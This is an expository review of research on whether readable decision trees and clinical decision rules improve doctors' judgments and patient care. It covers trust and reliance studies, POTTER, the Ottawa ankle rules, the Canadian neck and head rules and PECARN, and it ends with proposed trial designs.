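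A hospital could test its own staff in an afternoon by having 20 nurses each run 15 past patients through a tree and comparing the 300 readings with the computer's labels. If there were no mistakes in 300 independent readings, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. Readings by the same nurse are not fully independent, so the real limit would be somewhat higher. Asking the nurses to write down the reason for each label would also show how many of them list answers that did not affect the label.

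## Do people judge better with a tree in front of them?

A nurse can follow a tree to the right leaf and still make a worse decision than she would have made without it, for example by accepting the leaf's label when it does not fit the patient. To find out whether trees help, researchers have to compare people's final decisions with what happened. Many have instead asked easier questions, such as whether people like a tree or say they trust it.

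Trust is a belief about the model, which researchers usually measure with a rating. Reliance is how far people follow the model in practice, and performance is how often their final decisions are right. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, call reliance appropriate when users follow a correct recommendation and override a wrong one. They cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust ratings accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance, so a rating only weakly predicts even the same person's behavior.

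Trusting a tree more can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose a doctor labels 100 patients as high or low risk. She would label 80 correctly on her own, and a tree labels 85 correctly. The table shows how many she labels correctly if she follows the tree selectively, and if she follows it almost every time.

| | Patients | Right, following selectively | Right, following almost always |
|---|---|---|---|
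| Doctor and tree would both be right | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Only the tree would be right | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Only the doctor would be right | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Both would be wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 85 |

The doctor who almost always follows the tree agrees with it on 98 patients, and the selective doctor agrees with it on 89. A survey would probably show that the first doctor trusts the tree more, although she judges five fewer patients correctly. Nine of her mistakes count as over-reliance, because she would have judged those patients correctly without the tree.

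One of the nine might be the woman of 70 whom the heart-attack tree labels "low risk". Suppose her skin is cold and she has become confused, both possible signs of poor circulation, and the tree has no question about either. The doctor, who would have kept her under close observation without the tree, checks the three answers, finds them all correct and sends her to an ordinary ward.

### Studies that collect ratings

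Decision trees do well when researchers ask people for their opinions. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, showed medical students several models' explanations of a particular prediction. One group of 100 students judged models that predict heart disease from 13 measurements, and another 101 judged models that detect tumors in brain scans. They rated each explanation from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high), without knowing how accurate the models were.

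| Model | Heart: median rating | Heart: accuracy | Brain: median rating | Brain: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 74% | 4 | 58% |
| Random forest | 5 | 78% | 4 | 66% |
| Linear regression | 4 | 63% | 3 | 44% |
| Neural network | 2 | 84% | 2 | 89% |

The ratings for the tree and the forest did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that the forest did so well because the students never saw all 100 of its trees. If so, the students rated a picture of a tree rather than the whole forest that made the prediction.

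People can rate a model's explanation highly even when its predictions are almost useless. On the brain scans, the tree was right 58% of the time, while labeling every scan tumor-free would have been right 55% of the time. Students gave the tree's explanation a 4, twice the rating they gave the neural network, which was right 89% of the time. Herm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the models helped people do a task better.

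In *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practicing doctors to rate explanations of predictions about a disease in which fat and inflammation damage the liver. The doctors gave 10 sets of ratings for explanations of a tree and 14 for explanations of a random forest. The ratings did not differ significantly on any of the five questions, such as whether the explanation made medical sense. With so few ratings, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

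The tree also had little chance to stand out in this comparison, because the doctors never saw it as a diagram. For both models, they saw the patient's results, a chart of how much each measurement influenced the prediction, and a short text. The tree's text also gave the cut-offs along the patient's path through the tree, but several of these, including those for platelet count, made little medical sense. The tree also had a lower AUC than the other model (0.64 against 0.72).

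Babakov and colleagues showed experts only correct predictions, reasoning that they would probably recognize a wrong one and rate its explanation lower. This made the ratings fairer, but it removed every case in which an explanation could have helped a doctor catch an error.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 nurses and physicians about a neural network that warns when a ward patient may die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each person saw three kinds of explanation for five synthetic patients:

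- attributions, which show how much each reading contributed to the warning;
- counterfactuals, which show changed readings that would have brought the risk below the warning level;
- rules, which list conditions that are enough for the warning, such as a heart rate above 92 together with three other readings.

Clinicians rated their agreement that the explanation had increased their trust on a scale from −2 to +2, and the averages were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also scored highest for understanding. The rules resembled paths through a decision tree, but they described a neural network, and clinicians might respond differently to a model that actually works by such rules. Both the network and an expert classified all five patients as high risk, so the cases included no false alarms for clinicians to catch.

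Clinicians in an Italian study also preferred attributions to trees. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians in Pavia about explanations for predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to go to hospital. One explanation was an Araucana tree, a small surrogate tree grown for a single patient from similar cases, and another came from SHAP, a common method for producing attributions. Infectious-disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors were more divided, with 44% for SHAP and 36% for the tree, and one said the trees matched the flowcharts he already had in his head.

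Two of the clinicians thought aloud as they worked. On average they spent more than 30 seconds on each tree and 17 on each SHAP chart. Orłowska's (2024) thesis on the same experiment, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, also found that the trees took more mental effort and scored slightly lower.

These preferences can help a designer choose a screen layout, but they do not show whether anyone decided better. Clinicians tend to approve of explanations in general. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, found that clinicians considered the explanations useful in 20 of the 22 assessments where they were asked.

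### More trust with the same accuracy

*Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* (Zhang, Hall and colleagues, 2022) measured trust and performance in the same people. In this experiment at Cardiff University, 57 psychology students worked out which of two regions a wine came from, using seven measurements such as alcohol and color intensity. The researchers told them that an AI could do this almost perfectly. Three groups saw a surrogate tree of the AI with a depth of one, two or three, and a fourth group saw no tree. Everyone practiced on 60 wines with feedback and then classified 60 more without it.

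All three groups with a tree were much more accurate than the group without one, and about equally accurate as each other. Students with the deepest tree, of depth three, took roughly three times as long per wine as those with the shallowest, which had a single question, but trust in the AI rose with depth. Students who saw no tree generally trusted the AI more than those who had a tree of depth one or two.

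This is evidence of better performance, because the researchers scored every answer and compared students who had a tree with a group who didn't. But it covers only the easier part of the problem, which is using a tree that is usually right. The tree was close to an answer key, so students did well by following it and rarely had a reason to reject it.

The researchers then took the trees away, and accuracy fell significantly. They conclude that the trees had still helped the students learn. The group without a tree did not take this last test, so the size of any lasting benefit is hard to judge.

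Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used trees to teach people to recognize cases of suspected cancer that need further tests. A larger tree contains more knowledge but can overload the learner. The researchers measured how well people understood different trees, then built a program that predicts understanding from a tree's characteristics and helps select the most suitable tree. In a second round, with data on Crohn's disease, both understanding and classification improved significantly. The participants made the decisions themselves, so the result supports using trees to teach people, not to advise them.

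### Agreeing with wrong predictions

In the Italian study, half of the predictions were deliberately wrong. The clinicians knew that some would be, but they still agreed with 86% of all the predictions. They gave 100 answers, so they agreed 86 times. At most 50 of those agreements could have been with correct predictions, so the clinicians must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

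Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, but the study's design can't prove it. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and many of these patients may have been borderline. The clinicians did not record their own decision before seeing the prediction, so some might have made the same choice unaided. They also saw all three explanations before answering, so the study can't show whether the tree made the problem better or worse. The wrong predictions always came last, after five correct ones that may have made the clinicians more confident in the model.

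The strongest test of whether a visible model helps people notice errors used linear regression rather than trees. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and some people saw its weights while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

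People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. They did not follow it significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better if they had, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were far too high. People who could see the weights corrected these prices less than people who could not. The researchers suspect information overload. Someone busy working through the weights may not notice that an apartment has, say, one bedroom and three bathrooms.

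Two changes seemed to help. In the third experiment, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model's, so the researchers could calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves toward a recommendation. For example, a person who first says $700,000, sees the model's estimate of $900,000 and settles on $800,000 has moved halfway, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It was about the same whether people saw the simplest visible model or the most complex hidden one. But those who saw the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes than such participants had been in the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, some people also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights essentially disappeared.

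A tree may cause less overload than an equation because each case needs only a few questions. But it could still draw a doctor's attention away from what it leaves out, like the 70-year-old woman's cold skin and confusion. A hospital could easily copy both changes by asking for the doctor's judgment before showing the tree's prediction, and by flagging patients who differ from those in the training data. These experiments didn't try either change with trees, so the benefit is a reasonable guess.

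### Giving the wrong reason

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested two interpretable and two black-box models on two public-policy problems: identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing, and estimating house values so that tax officials could decide which homes to inspect. Participants had to predict a model's output for a particular student or house and name the feature that contributed most to it. They did no better with the interpretable models than with the black boxes.

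One weakness of trees was that people who saw the diagram often named the feature in the first question as the most important, whether or not it was. Suppose 30% of all students fail, and a tree's first question is whether a student has missed more than ten days. Among those who have not, 10% fail. The next question for this group is whether they have failed a course before, and 55% of those who have will fail again. For a student with good attendance and an earlier failure, the first answer lowers the risk from 30% to 10%, and the second raises it to 55%. A teacher who named attendance as the main reason for the high risk would offer the wrong kind of help.

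The experiment measured participants' understanding rather than the quality of their decisions, since they did not have to decide what to do for any student. It still casts doubt on the assumption that people will draw the right reasons from a tree just because they can see it.

### Surgeons with and without POTTER

The best evidence on doctors' judgments concerns POTTER, the phone app that estimates the risks of emergency surgery from optimal trees. *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery* (2023) describes an experiment based on 150 real patients. Thirty surgeons read descriptions of the patients' condition on arrival and predicted five outcomes within 30 days. Fifteen of the surgeons, chosen at random, could use POTTER before predicting. The table shows the AUCs, measured against the patients' actual outcomes.

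| Outcome | Surgeons alone | POTTER alone | Surgeons with POTTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.841 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| Bleeding that needed a transfusion | 0.735 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Pneumonia | 0.753 | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| Dependence on a ventilator | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.834 |
| Septic shock | 0.820 | 0.816 | 0.712 |

Surgeons with POTTER ranked patients better than surgeons without it for the first three outcomes. For ventilator dependence, POTTER did not help them, although it did very well on its own. They must have set aside much of its good advice, which is called under-reliance. For septic shock, surgeons with POTTER did worse than both the other surgeons and POTTER alone. Part of the gap between surgeons may reflect differences between two groups of only 15.

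POTTER alone did better on all five outcomes than the surgeons who used it. But the surgeons had only a written case, and a surgeon at the bedside can see things that POTTER's questions don't cover, so this result does not make surgeons redundant.

Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators*, asked 17 surgeons in Pittsburgh to estimate the risks for their own patients just before operating, and compared these estimates with those from POTTER, a tree-based risk calculator. The surgeons and POTTER had almost equal AUCs for predicting death (0.843 and 0.848) and time on a ventilator (0.874 and 0.876). The surgeons did better at predicting kidney failure (0.801 against 0.722), and POTTER did better on infections inside the abdomen (0.625 against 0.514), though neither predicted those infections well.

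*Surgeon Discusses Validation of POTTER in Emergency Laparotomy* (ACS Brief, 2025), from the American College of Surgeons, describes POTTER as widely used and better than surgeons at predicting outcomes. The experiment with written cases supports that comparison, but the Pittsburgh results do not. Both studies were small. Only 23 of the 150 Pittsburgh patients died, so an AUC of about 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way.

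Huckaby and colleagues also conclude that surgeons and POTTER both underestimated the risk of death, because their median predictions were 8.5% and 4.8% while 15% of the patients died. Medians are a poor basis for this conclusion. If nine patients have a risk of 5% and a tenth has a risk of 90%, the median is 5%, but the expected death rate is 13.5%. The predictions could have been much better calibrated than the comparison suggests.

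The experiment with 30 surgeons shows that a tree-based calculator can improve some judgments. It can't show that the improvement came from the trees being readable, because no group received the same risk estimates from a calculator with hidden workings. Surgeons might have improved just as much if they had seen only a percentage.

### A design that could answer the question

To separate how much the advice helps from how much seeing the tree helps, a study needs at least three groups judging the same cases. One group gets no help, one sees only the tree's prediction, and one sees the prediction and the whole tree. The cases should include the tree's mistakes at their normal rate, because over-relying on the tree does no harm when every prediction shown is correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared groups like these, but they used a linear equation instead of a tree and members of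 the public instead of doctors.

Such an experiment would need to be larger than most of those above. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 85%, each group would have to make about 900 independent decisions. Thirty doctors per group could make 900 decisions by judging 30 cases each, but decisions by the same doctor are not fully independent, so the experiment would need more doctors.

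## Do tree-based rules change what doctors do and what happens to patients?

Experiments with written cases can't show what doctors do in a busy emergency department, where they may not look at the tree. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested tree-based rules on real patients, mostly rules for deciding who needs a hospital bed, an X-ray or a CT scan. In some of these trials the rules cut testing by a quarter, and in others they changed nothing.

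### Chest pain

Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) tested whether advice from a computer-derived rule would change the care of 1,921 patients with chest pain at an urban teaching hospital. Hagen (1997), in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, identifies the rule as Goldman's chest-pain tree. The study alternated five-week periods with and without the advice, separated by two-week gaps, and repeated this cycle six times. During the advice periods, doctors received each patient's estimated risk and a recommendation on flowsheets and stickers, but nobody discussed the advice with them.

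Doctors admitted 52% of patients to hospital with the advice and 51% without it. In both cases, they sent 10% to the coronary care unit and the average stay was 4.9 days. Care did not change even for patients at low risk. With roughly 960 patients in each condition, the difference in admissions has a margin of error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small effect but not a large one.

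One likely reason is that doctors ignored the advice. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had attached a chest-pain rule to the back of patients' forms in a university hospital's emergency department. Doctors said they looked at it for 115 of 252 patients and that it changed one decision. More senior doctors used it less, and the usual reasons doctors gave for not using it were confidence in their own judgment and lack of time. The tree would also have made little difference, since in Goldman's own test it would have spared only 3 in every 100 patients without a heart attack an unnecessary stay in the unit.

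*What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) reports a much larger effect, found by accident. In 1984 and 1985, family-practice residents (doctors in training) at a 100-bed rural hospital sent 90% of patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit. In November 1987, Green presented these figures at a department conference and described a decision aid, which was a regression formula, not a tree, that turned seven findings into a probability. In the trial, which began the following July, residents carried a card with the probabilities in alternate weeks.

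The card made no visible difference. Residents sent 17 of 30 patients (57%) to the unit in weeks with it and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without it. But the rate had already fallen to 56% in the six months before the trial. The odds of going to the unit had dropped from about 9 to 1 in 1984 and 1985 to about 1.3 to 1. After adjustment for age, sex and risk, they were 0.165 times the earlier odds. The residents' decisions were now as accurate as the formula at its best.

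When Green and Mehr interviewed the residents, none could recall the probabilities, but they could accurately list the findings they were based on. Green and Mehr suspect the conference had taught the residents which findings to look at. They also showed that a doctor could match the formula without calculation. One of their simple strategies is in effect a fast-and-frugal tree, though they didn't call it that. It sends a patient to the unit if the ECG shows certain changes. Otherwise, it sends the patient there only if chest pain is the main complaint and at least one other finding on the list is present.

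The explanation is plausible but unproven. More than two years separated the first two periods, and the residents had changed. Doubtful admissions also came up often at later conferences, so fear of criticism may have played a part. In the explanation's favor, private doctors at the same hospital went on using the unit about as much as the residents once had. The trial was too small to show that the card was useless, since its result is compatible with anything from cutting the odds by almost two thirds to tripling them.

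A more determined effort succeeded at a large public hospital in Cook County, Illinois. In *Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage of patients*, Reilly and colleagues (2002) used a later rule from Goldman's group that predicts major heart complications within 72 hours. It sorts patients into four risk groups by their ECG and three warning signs, such as a systolic blood pressure below 100. The hospital adopted the rule as its standard of care after three months of testing and training. According to *Decision Rule Improves Cardiac Triage* (2003), doctors used the rule for 83% of patients, and its form left space for them to explain any departure from the recommendation.

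Among patients who had no complication, the share who went to an observation unit or an ordinary ward rose from 21% to 36%. That put about 144 fewer of the 973 such patients in the second period in closely monitored beds. All of the improvement came from patients in the very-low-risk group. After the rule was introduced, 33 of the 35 patients who had a complication were in monitored beds, compared with 8 of 9 before. The researchers conclude that the rule did not reduce safety, but nine patients in the earlier period are too few to show this. The margin of error for the change in the share of patients with complications who were in monitored beds runs from 11 points worse to 39 points better.

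The two periods were also more than two years apart, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of the gain. Even when doctors did not use the rule, they sent 27% of patients without complications to less intensive care, up from 21% in the earlier period. Still, a rule that doctors had helped test and were accountable for had a much larger effect than a sticker did.

### Ankle X-rays

The Ottawa ankle rules have the best record of any rule in this group. *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (Stiell, McKnight and colleagues, 1994) reported the first trial, which followed 2,342 adults at two hospitals. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the hospital that adopted the rules and rose by 2% at the one that did not.

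Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995), in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, then taught the rules to more than 200 doctors at eight Canadian hospitals through a one-hour lecture, handouts, pocket cards and posters. The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%, with a drop at every hospital. That is about 1,400 fewer ankle X-rays among the 6,489 patients in the second year.

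The researchers telephoned patients after ten days to look for missed fractures. They found 7 among 1,301 patients who had not been X-rayed (0.5%) and 3 among 732 who had (0.4%). The doctor had applied the rules correctly in only one of the seven cases. All ten patients healed without lasting effects. Patients without a fracture who were not X-rayed left about half an hour sooner than those who were, though this may be partly because their injuries were milder.

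This second trial had no comparison hospitals, but a randomized trial in Paris had a similar result. In *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules in France*, Auleley, Ravaud and colleagues (1997) assigned five teaching hospitals either to introduce the rules or to continue as before. Doctors with the rules requested X-rays for 78.9% of patients, down from 98%, while the others requested them for 99%. After the researchers withdrew everything except the posters, the rate rose to 83.1%.

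Several things favored the ankle rules. Nearly every patient was getting an X-ray, so there were many X-rays to cut. Doctors read the rules correctly for 97% of patients, and only 0.5% of patients insisted on an X-ray. Stiell and Wells's team also suspects that busy doctors find a plain "X-ray or no X-ray" easier to use than a probability of fracture. If so, losing the leaf probabilities when a tree becomes a list may help the rule spread.

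Teaching alone is often not enough, however. Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use*, reviewed 22 studies of efforts to get clinicians to use five imaging rules. In one of these projects, experts gave one-hour sessions on the ankle rules to staff from Ontario hospitals. The staff praised the sessions, but the X-ray rate at ten of the hospitals rose from 73% to 78%. At five hospitals that had declined the sessions because they were already introducing the rules themselves, it fell from 75% to 65%. Those five had presumably decided for themselves that they wanted fewer X-rays.

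### Necks and heads: the same campaign, opposite results

Stiell's group later ran two trials at the same 12 Canadian emergency departments, one of the Canadian C-Spine Rule for neck injuries and the other of the Canadian CT Head Rule for minor head injuries. In each trial, the researchers matched the hospitals in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to introduce the rule. Doctors there agreed to follow the rule, attended a one-hour session and received pocket cards. On every imaging request, they had to tick the rule's criteria or give a reason for overriding it.

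The neck results come from *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009), and the head results come from *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2010).

| | Neck imaging | Head CT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial | 11,824 | 4,531 |
| Imaging rate, hospitals with the campaign | 61.7% → 53.3% | 62.8% → 76.2% |
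| Imaging rate, other hospitals | 52.8% → 58.9% | 67.5% → 74.1% |
| Lowest rate expected from earlier research | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Doctors' reading of the rule was correct | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Imaging ordered despite a negative rule | 40 of 1,672 forms | 141 of 909 forms |
| Important injuries the rule identified | 23 of 23 | 88 of 88 |

The neck campaign worked, though perhaps less well than it appears from the table. The campaign hospitals happened to start with a higher rate than the others, so some of the fall in their rate and the rise in the other group's could be a drift back toward the average. But the effect lasted through the following year, when the researchers removed the reminders and went on counting without telling the hospitals. The rate was then 53.1% at the campaign hospitals and 61.7% at the others, a wider gap than before.

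The neck campaign also seems to have been safe. Of the roughly 1,700 patients at the campaign hospitals who went without imaging, none turned out to have an important neck injury, so the true rate of missed injuries is probably below 1 in 570.

The head campaign failed even though the rule identified every important injury and doctors interpreted it as well as they did the neck rule. They overrode a negative result on 16% of the head forms, compared with 2% of the neck forms.

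Interviews with doctors suggest why. Some thought even a trivial finding on a scan was worth recording, and many said that a scan was the quickest way to discharge a patient from a crowded department. Others expected the trauma team to order one anyway, or said that families wanted it. Doctors also found that they could get around the form without consequences. There was almost no room to reduce scanning, because doctors were already scanning about as few patients as the rule would have allowed. In that situation, reminding doctors to consider a scan could even increase scanning, and the scanning rate at one campaign hospital reached 94.6%.

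### Rules on a screen

Most hospitals now have electronic records, so software can show a rule while a doctor is deciding. Between 2011 and 2014, the PECARN network tested this with its head-injury rules for children at 13 emergency departments. At 11 of them, the software displayed the child's risk of an important brain injury and a recommendation about scanning. The other two served as controls.

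Among children at very low risk, CT use fell by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points at two of the four children's emergency departments with the software. The falls at the other two were smaller and could be due to chance. CT use did not fall consistently at the general departments with the software, which had been scanning only 2% to 4% of these children. The general department without the software cut its rate from 7.1% to 2.6% in the same period, so doctors were changing their habits even without it.

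*Implementation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Children* (Ballard, Kuppermann and colleagues, 2019) reports on children in the same trial whose risk was not negligible. CT use among them fell from 24.2% to 21.6%. Doctors diagnosed 37 of 37 important injuries at the first visit before the software was introduced and 32 of 33 afterward.

A children's emergency department in Beirut adopted the same rules in December 2013. *Does implementation of the PECARN rules for minor head trauma improve patient-centered outcomes in a lower resource emergency department* covers 1,362 children treated before or after the change. CT use fell from 21.6% to 18.6%, which could be due to chance. Among children under two it fell from 25.2% to 16.5%, which is less likely to be due to chance. The researchers had no comparison hospital, so they could not separate the effect of the rules from a general move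 away from scanning.

Reminders can also raise compliance with a rule without reducing tests. Kharel and colleagues describe a 2017 randomized trial by Tajmir at an urgent care center in Boston. Pop-up reminders about the ankle rules raised their documented use from 62% to 93%, but doctors with the reminders ordered ankle X-rays for 64% of patients, compared with 49% without them. A doctor who has to record each finding may look harder for tenderness and find more of it.

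In Calgary, Andruchow's 2021 trial of the CT Head Rule added regular feedback to the reminders. The scanning rate fell from 41.5% to 39.8% with this program and from 42.9% to 42.7% without it, so there was no clear difference. Of the 22 studies in the review, 16 had no comparison group, so the apparent successes among them need the most caution.

### Do the rules beat unaided doctors?

A rule can help only if it gives doctors information they lack or gets them to act on what they already know. Few researchers check the first condition. JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* summarizes a review by David Schriger and colleagues of 171 studies of decision aids. Only 15 of the 131 prospective studies compared the aid with doctors' own judgment. Six more comparisons had been published elsewhere, and the aid was better in two of the 21.

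One of the two aids that clearly beat doctors in this small collection was a black box, a neural network for patients with chest pain, according to ACEP Now's *Published clinical decision aids may lack validation*. The emergency physician Justin Morgenstern adds that doctors were better in 29% of the comparisons and about equal, or better on only some measures, in 46%. In *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (2023), he argues that hospitals should adopt a rule only if it beats ordinary judgment. The review covered one journal from 1998 to 2015 and counted single tests as well as formal rules, so its percentages may not hold for trees.

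Many of these comparisons also depend on how cautious the doctors and the rules are. In the Australian and New Zealand study of three head-injury rules, by Franz Babl and colleagues, doctors scanned 10% of the children, far fewer than PECARN would have placed outside its low-risk group.

In an invented example, 90 of 10,000 children have an important injury. Doctors scan 1,000 children and catch 88 of the injuries. Scanning every child outside a rule's low-risk group would catch all 90 but take 4,500 scans. Whether finding two more injuries justifies 3,500 more scans depends on how a hospital weighs a missed injury against the cancer risk from radiation. PECARN's flowchart avoids part of this problem because it lets doctors observe many of these children instead of scanning them.

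This helps explain why, in the trials, rules cut testing where doctors had been testing nearly everyone, as with ankle injuries in Canada and France, but did little where doctors were already selective, as with very low-risk children in general emergency departments. Patients in the successful trials mostly benefited by waiting less or avoiding an unnecessary test, and none of the trials showed that a rule saved lives.

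### The trial nobody has run

These trials don't show whether it matters that doctors can read the rule, because none compared a readable rule with an equally accurate opaque one. They compared a rule with no rule, or one way of promoting a rule with another. The successful trials also combined the rule with lectures, policies, forms or feedback. In the neck and head campaigns, doctors could read both rules equally well but followed only one.

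The closest thing to evidence that readability helps is the experience of Green and Mehr's residents, who seem to have improved by learning which findings mattered. Software that reported only a number could not have taught them that. But they learned it from a list of findings in a regression formula, so the benefit did not require a tree.

A direct test could use the same three groups as the design for written cases: no help, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with the whole tree. The same tree would supply the advice to both groups that receive it, because a tree and a neural network give different advice for some patients. Doctors in both of these groups would have to enter the same 15 findings, although the tree uses only a few, so that those who saw only the recommendation could not work out the tree from the software's questions.

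Researchers would have to randomize whole hospitals, since doctors who had seen the tree would remember it when it was hidden. Both software groups would need the same training time, and researchers would need a year of records from before the trial to check whether the hospitals were already different. The main outcomes would be unnecessary tests and injuries missed within 30 days. The researchers should also count how often doctors override the advice when it is right and when it is wrong, because a visible tree is supposed to help them tell the difference. The Ottawa ankle rules would be a poor choice for this trial because they miss so few fractures that doctors would have almost no dangerous errors to catch.

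Such a trial would need about 1,530 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in scanning from 60% to 55%, if all decisions were independent. But patients at one hospital see the same doctors, so their treatment is more alike. If 2% of the variation in scanning lies between hospitals and each hospital enrolls 500 patients, each group would need about 11 times as many patients, or about 16,800 at 34 hospitals. Adjusting for each hospital's earlier scanning rate would reduce the number needed, but the Canadian trials had only six hospitals per group.

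A hospital choosing between a readable tree and a more accurate black box would want a fourth group that used the black box. Comparing that group with the others would show which system led to better care, but it would not separate the effects of accuracy and readability.
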